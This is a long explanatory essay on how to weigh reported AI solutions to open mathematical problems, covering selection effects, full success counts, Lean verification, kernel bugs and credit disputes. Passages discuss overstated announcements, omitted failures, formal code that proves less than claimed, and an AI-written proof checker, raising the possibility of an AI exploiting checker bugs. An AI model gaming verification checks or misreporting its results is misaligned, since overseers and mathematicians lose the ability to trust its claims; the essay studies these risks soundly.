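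A list from May 2026 could help test how well mathematicians judge what cannot yet be solved. *AI and Number Theory* (Shi, 2026) records problems from a workshop in California, including some that people generally consider "out of reach of current methods" and likely to require new ideas. Mathematicians could count how many of these are still open after a fixed number of years, which would capture correct verdicts as well as wrong ones. They would also need to note whether each solution used existing methods, because the experts would have misjudged the problem itself only if it did.

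## How far one solved problem should change a forecast

After November 20, anyone who had expected the Riemann hypothesis to stay open for decades had to decide how much else to reconsider. Probability theory implies that the same achievement can be strong evidence about AI or almost none, depending on how many other problems AI tried and who chose the one everybody is talking about.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

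Bayes' rule, named after the 18th-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 10 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 9. To take account of new evidence, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster is weighing two hypotheses, "AI is broadly able to solve hard problems" and "AI sometimes gets lucky," and puts the odds on broad ability at 1 to 9. Suppose also that a broadly able system solves any given hard problem 20 percent of the time, and a lucky one 0.5 percent of the time. These figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

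Suppose somebody names one problem in advance and AI solves it. If the chance of a solution was 20 percent with broad ability and 0.5 percent without it, the likelihood ratio is 40. The odds of broad ability go from 1:9 to 40:9, so its probability rises from 10 percent to about 82 percent. Yudkowsky's argument that the Riemann hypothesis was a warning sign relies on a ratio of this kind.

Now suppose a company tries 700 problems and announces one success without mentioning the rest. A lucky system fails on all 700 with probability 0.995⁷⁰⁰, or about 3 percent, so it solves at least one 97 percent of the time. A broadly able system practically always does. The likelihood ratio is 1.03, and belief that the system is broadly able rises from 10 percent to 10.3 percent. The table shows the cases between these two, for an observer who learns only that AI solved at least one of the problems it tried.

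| Problems tried | Chance of a success by luck | Chance with broad ability | Likelihood ratio | Belief in broad ability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 20% | 40 | 82% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 89% | 18 | 67% |
| 50 | 22% | almost 100% | 4.5 | 33% |
| 700 | 97% | almost 100% | 1.03 | 10.3% |

Under these beliefs, the chance that AI solves the next named problem starts at about 2.5 percent (10 percent of 20 percent, plus 90 percent of 0.5 percent). After a success on a problem named in advance, it rises to about 16 percent. After a success picked from 700, it is still about 2.5 percent. Even certainty that AI has broad ability would raise it only to 20 percent, because this example assumes that an AI with broad ability has a 20 percent chance of solving a named problem. The traders who put P versus NP above 50 percent after the Riemann proof must have had a much stronger ability in mind.

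Even a success chosen after the fact refutes the claim that AI can never solve an open problem. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) makes this point when it calls results such as the unit distance disproof an "existence proof." Such results show that AI can make important contributions to mathematics, but not how often it does.

### What the failures add

Forecasters learn much more when a company also reports its failures. In the example, an AI relying on luck would solve 3.5 of 700 problems on average, and one with broad ability would solve 140. Each success multiplies the odds of broad ability by 40, and each failure multiplies them by 0.8/0.995, or about 0.804. A single failure is weak evidence, but 699 failures far outweigh one success, so a forecaster who learns that AI solved exactly one problem in 700 should all but rule out broad ability. The successes and failures roughly cancel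 out at 39 successes. The probability of broad ability is then about 7.5 percent, and a 40th success in the 700 would raise it to 80 percent.

No real forecast should change this much because of one problem. The jump is so sudden because the example allows only two success rates and treats the problems as independent. In practice, one new method can solve several related problems, so 40 successes may provide far fewer than 40 separate pieces of evidence.

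The 82 percent result for a single named problem also depends heavily on the assumptions. If a merely lucky system would solve the problem 2 percent of the time instead of 0.5 percent, the likelihood ratio drops to 10 and belief reaches only 53 percent. With the other assumptions unchanged, a forecaster who starts at 1 percent instead of 10 ends at 29 percent. If luck works only once in 2,000 problems, a success picked from 700 becomes useful evidence, because luck would produce one only 30 percent of the time, and belief would rise from 10 to 27 percent. Nobody has measured how often a merely lucky system would prove something like the Riemann hypothesis, so the 82 percent figure is only illustrative.

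Repeated attempts at one problem weaken the evidence from a success much as attempts at many problems do. Claude had already failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026. If 20 independent attempts were made, each with the probabilities above, luck would produce at least one success 9.5 percent of the time and broad ability would do so 99 percent of the time. A success would then raise belief in broad ability to 54 percent instead of 82. The other problems that people named matter too. If they had named only the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP, and AI had seriously attempted both but solved only the Riemann hypothesis, the figure would be 78 percent instead of 82.

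### Tests that record every attempt

In his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not," and that companies often leave out the number of attempts and their cost. *FrontierMath Erdős*, which quotes him, describes announced solutions as a numerator without a denominator. Collecting more announcements does not show how many attempts failed. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of open problems that AI reportedly solved, presents its list as evidence of the kinds of claims people make, "rather than as a definitive count."

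Google DeepMind published a full count for one large run. From December 2 to 9, 2025, it set Aletheia, a research agent built on its model Gemini Deep Think, to work on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened at each stage. Aletheia's own checking component passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians set aside 12 as ambiguous and graded the other 200:

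- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 were correct only for a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, and often a trivial one.
- 13 correctly answered the intended question. For eight of these, a solution was already in the literature, and the other five seemed to be new.

The success rate is therefore 9 percent counting all 63 technically correct answers, 1.9 percent counting only the 13, and 0.7 percent counting only the five. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating even 13 in 700 as a rate of successful proof, because the 13 include old solutions that the AI looked up as well as new ones, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open. In a second paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Google DeepMind reports that Aletheia solved four open questions by itself, and describes most of the open problems it solved as "quite elementary."

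Aletheia solved four or five of the 700 problems, close to the 3.5 that the example attributes to luck. Luck is not quite the right word, because Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open through "obscurity rather than difficulty" and that the right expert could easily have solved any of them. They single out one, number 1051, as slightly non-trivial and of mild wider interest. Someone who heard only about that one would have overestimated Aletheia. The full count is fairly strong evidence that AI was not broadly able to solve open problems in December 2025.

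Feng and colleagues add that stories about AI speeding up mathematics usually leave out the hours people spend checking wrong answers and searching for earlier solutions. In their project, the search took the longest.

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) chose the problems instead of leaving the choice to the AI companies. They shared ten questions from their own research that they had answered but not published, and kept the answers encrypted for a week while anyone could attempt the questions. According to Scientific American, five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google's appeared to be correct, although experts disagreed about one of Google's six. Each company solved problems that the other did not, so together they solved as many as eight.

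The combined figure involves mild selection, because it takes the better answer to each question after the fact. Five or six in ten is a better guide to how one of these systems would do on an eleventh question. On the example's figures, a system relying on luck would solve five or more of ten problems about once in a billion tries, so even this small test is decisive evidence against luck of that kind. But the questions were lemmas, and each had a fairly short proof that a mathematician had already found. First Proof is therefore much better evidence of whether AI can help with research of this sort than of whether it can settle famous conjectures.

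It was also unclear what the organizers had tested, since the companies ran their own models and might have had human help. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the second round, in which the organizers ran four systems themselves: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three that university teams had built around publicly available models. *FrontierMath Erdős* adds that thirty referees graded the 39 submissions, with neither side knowing who the other was. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, but this figure again combines the results of all the systems.

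Drawing the problems at random also prevents selection. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) collected conjectures from mathematics papers posted since February 2026 and removed those that did not seem to be open, leaving 1,924. They drew 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each. An OpenAI model tried every conjecture, then two more models tried the unsolved ones, with access to the earlier attempts. A typical attempt cost less than two dollars.

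The models proposed counterexamples to 70 of the 200 conjectures and proofs of 55. A fresh copy of the same model reviewed each answer, and 84 percent passed, or about 105. No expert checked them, so the number of correct answers could be well below 105. Many of the counterexamples were very simple, including a graph with a single vertex, and may only have exploited careless wording. About 60 percent of those that passed review in the first two rounds were of a kind that a specialist would routinely try.

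Even a much lower figure would be far above Aletheia's rate, and random sampling removes the bias in which problems we hear about. But a conjecture that appeared in February 2026 had not been open for long, so the sampled problems may not have been hard.

### Lists of difficult problems

The questions in FrontierMath: Open Problems had all resisted serious attempts. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, even a problem in the lowest of the four tiers must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. Epoch runs each tested model four times on every problem and checks the answers with a computer program, so the list includes only problems whose solution is an object that a program can examine, such as a graph or an algorithm.

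Mantell and Stewart report that by the end of July 2026, AI had solved three of the list's 50 problems, or 6 percent. Epoch AI guesses that 10 to 40 percent of the problems have no solution that its programs could confirm. That would leave 30 to 45 problems, of which three is 7 to 10 percent. The progress was recent, since the total on May 1 was one or fewer, according to the answer to Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*.

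Repeating a test can help show whether a success was luck. After Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained the first solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, Epoch AI repeated the test with its own software. Epoch's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could all solve the problem at least some of the time. A system with a 0.5 percent chance of solving it would be very unlikely to succeed again within a few tries, and three such systems would be even less likely to all succeed. The problem was evidently within reach of that generation of models.

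Even a published list can introduce selection effects if its contents change. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the group removed a problem an AI had solved in March because it decided that no solution would have been worth publishing. In July it removed another that, in hindsight, was not notable enough. If Epoch looks harder at a problem's importance once AI has solved it, the remaining list will understate what AI can do. In June it stopped displaying failed attempts on its website, which makes it harder for readers to see how many attempts a success took.

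The total also depends on who gets the credit. In August the group classed a problem about the Mathieu group M₂₃ as solved by humans, because the mathematicians involved could not separate their own ideas from the AI's. A month later it added a third label, "human + AI," for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and suggested counting these as AI solutions in analyses with only two categories.

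The 68 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* are the closest thing to a list of hard problems named in advance. Bloom chose them in August 2026 as the most difficult and interesting Erdős problems still open, and he estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five of that quality. Seventeen of the 68 had solutions by October 29. OpenAI's October release accounted for many of these at once.

In the example, luck would solve on average a third of one problem out of 68, and broad ability about 14. Comparing these figures with the 17 problems solved is too generous to AI, because the 17 include any that people solved without it, and there was no limit on attempts or spending. The benchmark's own runs had limits, and the best model scored 3 percent. Seven of the problems also concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and a single new idea about these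 could conceivably settle several. Even so, 17 solutions in under three months are hard to explain as luck, and together they are better evidence than any one of them would be alone.

### OpenAI's October release

Forecasters can roughly estimate the success rate behind the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 major open problems. The manuscripts cover 372 of them, or 9 percent. OpenAI considers 63 percent of the 372 fully solved. That is about 234 problems, or 6 percent of all those the model tried. The model solved special cases of another 27 percent of the 372.

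Luck, at a 0.5 percent success rate, would have solved about 20 of the 4,000 problems, and broad ability, at 20 percent, would have solved about 800, but neither matches the actual result. With this many problems, we can estimate the success rate directly rather than choose between two invented hypotheses, and the natural estimate is about 6 percent. It would fall if mathematicians found serious errors. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. But about 156 of the results, or 42 percent, came with a complete formal proof, which is still nearly eight times the number luck would produce.

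Each result also seems to have taken few tries. OpenAI said almost all of them came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues put the average at three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, very roughly $100 to $1,000, which is too little to run the thousands of agents OpenAI reportedly used on Navier–Stokes. The proof of the weaker Riemann hypothesis was an exception and probably took far more. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders cannot check most of this.

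Two other figures show how much a success rate depends on the list of problems. OpenAI had given a rate of 45 percent in an earlier announcement. The fall to 9 percent would be alarming if the two sets of problems were equally hard, but nobody can tell whether they were without knowing how OpenAI chose them. The October results also include apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. That is 18 percent, twice the rate for the 4,000 as a whole. Important problems are not necessarily difficult, but this rate is evidence against the suspicion that the model succeeded only on problems nobody cared about.

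Some of the 372 results depend on others. Leech and colleagues note that the solution to one of the most famous problems, a version of Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, relies on two other new results in the release. Four other papers cite the weaker Riemann hypothesis. An error in one proof could therefore invalidate several, and one good idea may account for several successes.

In December, djbinder wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that AI systems had "recently become superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems," and that in a few months AI, or people relying heavily on it, had solved dozens. Calling AI "superhuman" requires comparing its success rate with a human one. A list of open problems is a poor source for the human rate because it leaves out every problem people have already solved. When Feng and colleagues wrote their paper, Bloom's website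 listed 1,179 Erdős problems and classed 483 of them, or 41 percent, as solved. People had solved nearly all of those, but it took them decades. The case for "superhuman" is therefore strongest for speed. On the problems Bloom picked in August, AI did in weeks what mathematicians had not done in many years, though people might also have solved some of them with as much money and attention.

### Slow progress on elliptic curves

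For many years, the search for elliptic curves of high rank made very little progress. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for solutions in which x and y are fractions. The rank is the number of independent solutions from which all the others can be calculated, apart from a finite number of exceptions. Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily large. Finding curves of large rank is one of the tasks in Epoch AI's collection of open problems.

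Noam Elkies found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28 in 2006. The record did not rise again until 2024, when Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29. At that pace, a forecaster would not expect another increase soon, so an AI that raised the record would provide some evidence of its ability. But a higher record would not settle whether ranks have a limit.

Somebody could reasonably have picked this problem as the test of AI instead of the Riemann hypothesis, which is a reason to look at all the problems people might have named, not only the one that made the news. A yes-or-no score would also hide the size of any improvement. Epoch AI's general rule for records is to mark a problem as solved once somebody breaks the initial record, so a curve of rank 30 would count as much as one of rank 50.

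### "Easier than expected"

When AI solves a problem named in advance, a skeptic can still object that the problem may have been easier than expected. This objection is legitimate, because the likelihood ratio of 40 depends on the problem being as hard as it looked. Häggström, however, considers the objection mostly a way to avoid an unwelcome conclusion.

To include the objection in the example, suppose there was a 10 percent chance all along that the problem was easy, in which case a lucky system would solve it 10 percent of the time and a broadly able one 90 percent of the time. If the problem was hard, the earlier figures apply. Overall, a lucky system would now succeed 1.45 percent of the time and a broadly able one 27 percent, so the likelihood ratio falls from 40 to about 19, and belief in broad ability rises to 67 percent instead of 82. The probability that the problem was easy also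 rises, from 10 percent to 45. One success therefore makes both explanations more likely, although the objection implies that they compete. Belief in broad ability would fall further, to 50 percent, only if mathematicians later confirmed that the problem had been easy, and it would still be five times the starting figure.

The objection is stronger when the successes come from a long list of problems. Among thousands of problems that look equally hard, some are easier than they look, and AI will tend to solve those first. Most of the 372 problems in OpenAI's release were probably easier than the average of the 4,000. It is harder to say this of the Riemann hypothesis, because people singled it out long before AI could seriously attempt it.

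Soares, whom Häggström quotes, accepts the objection but replies that much better AI algorithms may also be easier to find than people expect. His reply treats the ease of the problem, rather than the ability of the AI, as the surprise. Other problems may also be easier than expected, including some that would be dangerous to solve.

How much solving the Riemann hypothesis should change a forecast about AI research depends on why the problem was easier than expected. If mathematicians had missed a route particular to that problem, its solution would reveal nothing about AI algorithms. If experts generally overestimate the difficulty of problems that only people have worked on, AI research could also be easier than expected. The 17 solutions on Bloom's list favor the second explanation, at least within mathematics, because he chose the problems for their difficulty and a quarter of them had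 solutions within three months. These solutions can't show that the same holds for AI algorithms.

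## What must be checked before a result counts

A likelihood ratio is useful only if the AI did what people say it did. If the AI found an old answer, solved an easier version of the problem or carried out a mathematician's plan, the result is weaker evidence than it appears. Six questions cover most of what can go wrong: whether the answer is new, whether it settles the question people had asked, whether it is correct, how much the AI did on its own, what it cost, and how many attempts failed.

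### Ten solutions that already existed

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved them. On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. Hassabis called the announcement embarrassing, and Weil deleted it.

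Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, the researchers who ran the search, had been more careful. They had sent GPT-5 thousands of queries, and they accurately described the ten problems as "listed as open." Weil's rewording implied that nobody had solved the problems, when the solutions were only missing from one man's list.

The search was still useful, because a paper can solve an Erdős problem without mentioning Erdős or using his terms. But a good search tool with no mathematical ability could have found the same ten papers, so finding them was almost no evidence that AI can solve open problems.

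Novelty is hard to confirm because nobody can prove that no earlier solution exists. The risk of missing one is greatest with obscure problems. For example, eight of Aletheia's 13 correct answers to Erdős problems were already in the literature. The risk was negligible with the Riemann hypothesis, since an earlier accepted proof would have been world news.

Nine outside mathematicians wrote a companion paper to OpenAI's unit distance result of May 2026. A computer could have checked the logic, but it took these mathematicians to establish that the answer was new and that many of the ingredients were already known.

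### The outside force in the Navier–Stokes problem

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution was new, but some mathematicians doubted that it answered the right question. The equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force, such as gravity. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Charles Fefferman's official description of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them is enough. Two state that a smooth flow stays smooth forever when f is zero. The other two state that a flow can break down, and for these the solver may choose any f that is smooth and meets certain limits on its size.

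OpenAI proved a statement of the second kind. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that most experts leave the force f out when they write down the problem, because they assumed it didn't affect whether a flow breaks down. The magazine concluded that AI had solved the problem as written but not as many experts imagine it, and it expected some of them to call the force a loophole. Hales uses a more exact name for the result, "Navier-Stokes forced blowup," in his list of formally proved theorems.

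The prize rules had always allowed a force, so the objection matters less for judging AI than for understanding fluids. A smooth force never becomes infinite, so the singularity still has to come from the fluid itself. But the solver can choose a force that steers the flow at every moment, and in September nobody knew whether a fluid could form a singularity without one.

On November 20 Alpöge and Buckmaster announced that it could. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes Tao's comparison of this with two other results from the same day. Tao described the Navier–Stokes argument as readable but incomplete, so anyone who insisted on the version without a force had a serious claim to examine but not yet a finished proof.

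### Credit and cost

OpenAI's agents built on earlier work by Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba. In his 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa developed a way of studying singularities without the computer simulations that most work in the area relied on. By 2023 he and Córdoba had used it to produce a singularity in the Euler equations with a rough outside force. The force on each layer of their flow was smooth, but the sum of all the forces was not, a gap that OpenAI's agents filled. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

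Buckmaster and Alpöge were working on the same step, using models from several companies. On August 15 they obtained a singularity in the Euler equations with a smooth force, and by August 22 had verified it in Lean. OpenAI admits that rumors of their progress prompted its own attempt. It concedes that they were first with the Euler equations and claims only the Navier–Stokes result.

The two sides disagree about much of the rest. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI concentrated on outside forces only after hearing about his work, and that it offered him sole authorship of the Navier–Stokes paper while trying to exclude Alpöge, who works for a competitor. He says Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, told him that the model had not had access to his private prompts, but would not say whether OpenAI had trained it on user data. Aaronson notes that OpenAI's version differs substantially,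 and Bubeck has published a response.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had only an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of the equations, so the agents can't have copied the whole solution from them. But even a rumor that one approach was working could have helped a great deal, because mathematicians had tried many approaches and the agents could then have stopped searching among the others. The result is therefore good evidence that AI can complete a difficult research program and weaker evidence that it can choose one.

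OpenAI has disclosed more about the computing than companies usually do. Its 10,000 or so agents ran for 88 hours and exchanged almost five million messages. Another model then took 17 hours to write the formal proof. If all the agents ran the whole time, they ran for a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century for a single agent running continuously. Bubeck estimated the cost at several million dollars, and Aaronson put it at no less than about $15 million. Aaronson's figure comes to about $17 per agent-hour.

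Knowing what a solution cost helps readers estimate how often AI could repeat the feat at current prices, although a high cost does not make the solution less correct. Knowing the cost also makes comparisons with people fairer, because few mathematicians have ever had $15 million to spend on one problem. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI set agents in groups of various sizes to work on several variants of the equations. To judge how reliable the system is, an outsider would need to know how many of those runs failed.

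### What a Lean check establishes

Alpöge's Riemann proof came as 17 million lines in 175,187 files, with no written paper. Torres reports that Alpöge explained this by saying written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. That is about four times the length Landymore gives. No team of referees could read that much, so verifying the proof depended almost entirely on the computer checks.

Buzzard had published a guide to such checks eight days earlier on Xena, his blog. It tells readers to ask four questions about any Lean proof written by AI:

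1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the statement in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel, the small program that checks each step?

A person has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Buzzard gives a deliberately wrong two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version, but a different mistake could make a famous conjecture easy to prove.

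The Riemann hypothesis was less likely than most theorems to be misstated in Lean, because mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts had vetted. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the code, which states that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number (−2, −4, −6, ...), then the real part of s is ½. A number theorist can compare that with a textbook in a minute. But one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that mathlib does not contain. Somebody has to check those lines before a proof of the formal statement can count as a proof of the conjecture.

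People also have to check that the code states the paper's main theorem. OpenAI supplied Lean code for 290 of its October results, and Buzzard found that in about 38 cases the code does not. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the full conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

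Compiling is simple in principle but takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine 13 million lines of code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until the company lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people compiled the code within about a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities report that everyone got the same exported file.

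To answer the third question, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement of the hypothesis and importing only mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves this statement. Sutherland also listed every axiom, or unproved assumption, that the proof depends on, and found only Lean's three standard axioms. The list would have shown any added assumptions and any gaps left by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, which Lean allows.

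### Bugs in the checker

The fourth question became urgent in the summer of 2026. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof was invalid because it relied on a part of a definition that Lean's kernel had failed to check.

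More worryingly, a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, had also accepted the false proof. Its bug was different from Lean's, and its developers had just fixed it. De Moura, who created Lean, argues that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed separate bugs in two programs. But people have to use current versions, and the checkers have to be independent. A third program, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because it had copied the faulty part of Lean's design.

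The developers fixed the bug in Lean within hours of learning about it and then added more checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the program and its proof under the close supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner, according to de Moura (2026) in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*.

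So an AI model wrote con-leche, one of the programs that checked its own most famous result. This would be a serious problem if con-leche had been the only checker, but Lean's official kernel and nanoda, both written by people, also accepted the proof. Nothing suggested that Claude had tried to cheat, either. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to.

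Sutherland's run of nanoda took only 28 minutes, and con-leche took just over three. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes repeating the main checks on computers at the University of Waterloo, again with no errors. Six checkers also accepted the shorter version of the proof. The theorem could now be wrong only if all of these programs shared an undiscovered fault or the foundations of mathematics were inconsistent, which is more assurance than human refereeing has ever offered.

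### The theorem and the paper

A formal proof does not guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a small example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They gave ChatGPT a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version of it. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct factors, so the code compiled even though the original argument was wrong.

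They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function by using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker, and the code proves it by a different calculation. Another estimate differs so much between the paper and the code that the bounds are hard to compare.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the paper contains a mistake, but they want referees to examine the written proof as they would any other. They also show that no computer program can faithfully translate every mathematical text. That result does not prevent specialists from comparing one paper with one body of code.

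The mismatch matters a great deal to mathematicians who hope to reuse the lemmas, but not to someone who only wants to know whether AI solved the problem. The Riemann proof had no paper to mistranslate. Rubinstein has begun a readable account of it with the help of models from three companies. By November 22, his account had reached 265 pages and still depended on 13 hypotheses that he had not proved in ordinary mathematical language.

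### A debunking that failed

On the day Alpöge announced the proof, a woman who says she is a physics graduate student posted on X that she had found a potentially fatal flaw. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared her claim. The prediction market Polymarket also mentioned it, and Singal thinks this may have moved the odds slightly. The woman repeated her claim on November 23, two days after the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, and linked to her own paper. According to Singal, Marcus took her side and helped spread her claims, although his own essay praised the proof.

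Skepticism was reasonable on the first day because even specialists found Alpöge's note hard to follow. One told Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* that it read as if an insane person had written it and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. By November 23, however, a general complaint about the code was no longer enough. To refute the result, a critic would have to show that mathlib states the hypothesis incorrectly, that the proof uses a hidden assumption, or that all the checkers share a bug. Other people can test each of these possibilities, and the experts who did found nothing wrong.

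Masullo's rival proof had no formal check. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the draft on November 20, a year earlier than planned. Within about eight hours, several people had told him about problems they had found using AI models. Critics could point to particular passages, but nobody could run a program to settle whether the problems were real.

### Who did what in the Riemann proof

The computer checks cannot show how much of the proof came from Claude. For that we depend mainly on Alpöge, whose note Mowshowitz quotes at length. The note includes a timeline from October 6, when OpenAI released a related result, to November 16, the date of the proof of the generalized hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions.

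The note gives one example of how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Mathematicians proved long ago a version of the Riemann hypothesis for "function fields," in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, uses polynomials that equal zero at the same point many times over. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repetition. Alpöge's two ideas from the simplified problem led him and Claude to consider a chain of "theta lifts," which turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each link standing in for one repetition. Claude suggested using √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X.

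Alpöge writes that "tens of such" moments occurred and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. By his account, he chose the direction and Claude supplied many of the decisive steps. Claude therefore did a large share of the work but was not fully autonomous, which supports Marcus's objection about guidance. Quanta Magazine also writes that the proof seems to have needed its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results.

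The objection limits what the proof shows, but the proof is still evidence. Number theorists had worked on the hypothesis for more than 160 years, many of them as expert as Alpöge, and none had proved it. He succeeded in about six weeks with Claude. The result establishes that an outstanding mathematician working with a 2026 model can do what outstanding mathematicians could not do alone. We don't know how a less expert user would have done with Claude, or how Claude would have done without a guide.

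The account also comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude. He seems generous to Claude, and as an employee he has some reason to be. The complete record of his prompts and Claude's answers would be better evidence than his memory. Newer models may have learned the proof in training, so the experiment can no longer be repeated on them with someone else in his place.

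### Authorship and disclosure

The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, asks authors to disclose their use of AI. It also states that credit and responsibility belong to people, not to automated systems. David Holmes, who helped to write it, told Quanta Magazine that an author traditionally had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for mistakes and could answer questions. An AI model can fill only some of these roles.

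Gowers disagrees with part of the declaration. He points out that OpenAI's model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" to disprove the unit distance conjecture, but he thinks it is right that no human has received credit for the solution itself. OpenAI has signed its recent results with the company's name, Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers.

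Readers can't tell from any of these bylines how much the AI did. "OpenAI" could mean one prompt or months of guidance. A short statement of who chose the problem, who proposed the approach and who checked the answer would be more useful. Hexagon, a new site for mathematics papers, partly addresses this by requiring contributors to disclose how much of the text AI wrote and how much of the work they understand themselves. Any such rule depends on contributors' honesty, though. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose AI use, but Johannes Schmitt, who also co-wrote the declaration, says some people are not disclosing it truthfully.

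### Blind prediction in biology

Laboratory science has no formal proofs, so scientists rely on blind prediction, replication and controlled trials. Each takes longer than checking a proof in Lean and leaves more room for doubt.

CASP, a contest that has tested methods for predicting protein structure every two years since 1994, is the best example of blind prediction. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The organizers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured, or are about to measure, but have not published. Teams receive only the amino acid sequence and submit predicted shapes, which independent assessors then compare with the measurements. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many amino acids are close to their true positions. Researchers informally regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

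Google DeepMind's first version of AlphaFold won in 2018, but its median score on the hardest proteins was below 60. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 over all proteins and 87 on the hardest ones. John Jumper and colleagues reported in Nature in 2021 that AlphaFold 2's typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

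Most of the six questions can be answered from CASP's design. The teams could not look up the answers, the organizers fixed the scoring beforehand, and AlphaFold's bad predictions counted along with its good ones. The contest did not test whether AlphaFold could predict how proteins move or which drugs would bind to them.

### The dispute over new materials

In November 2023 a team led by Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that uses AI to plan recipes, mix powders, heat them and identify the products with X-rays. The team reported in Nature that in 17 days the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

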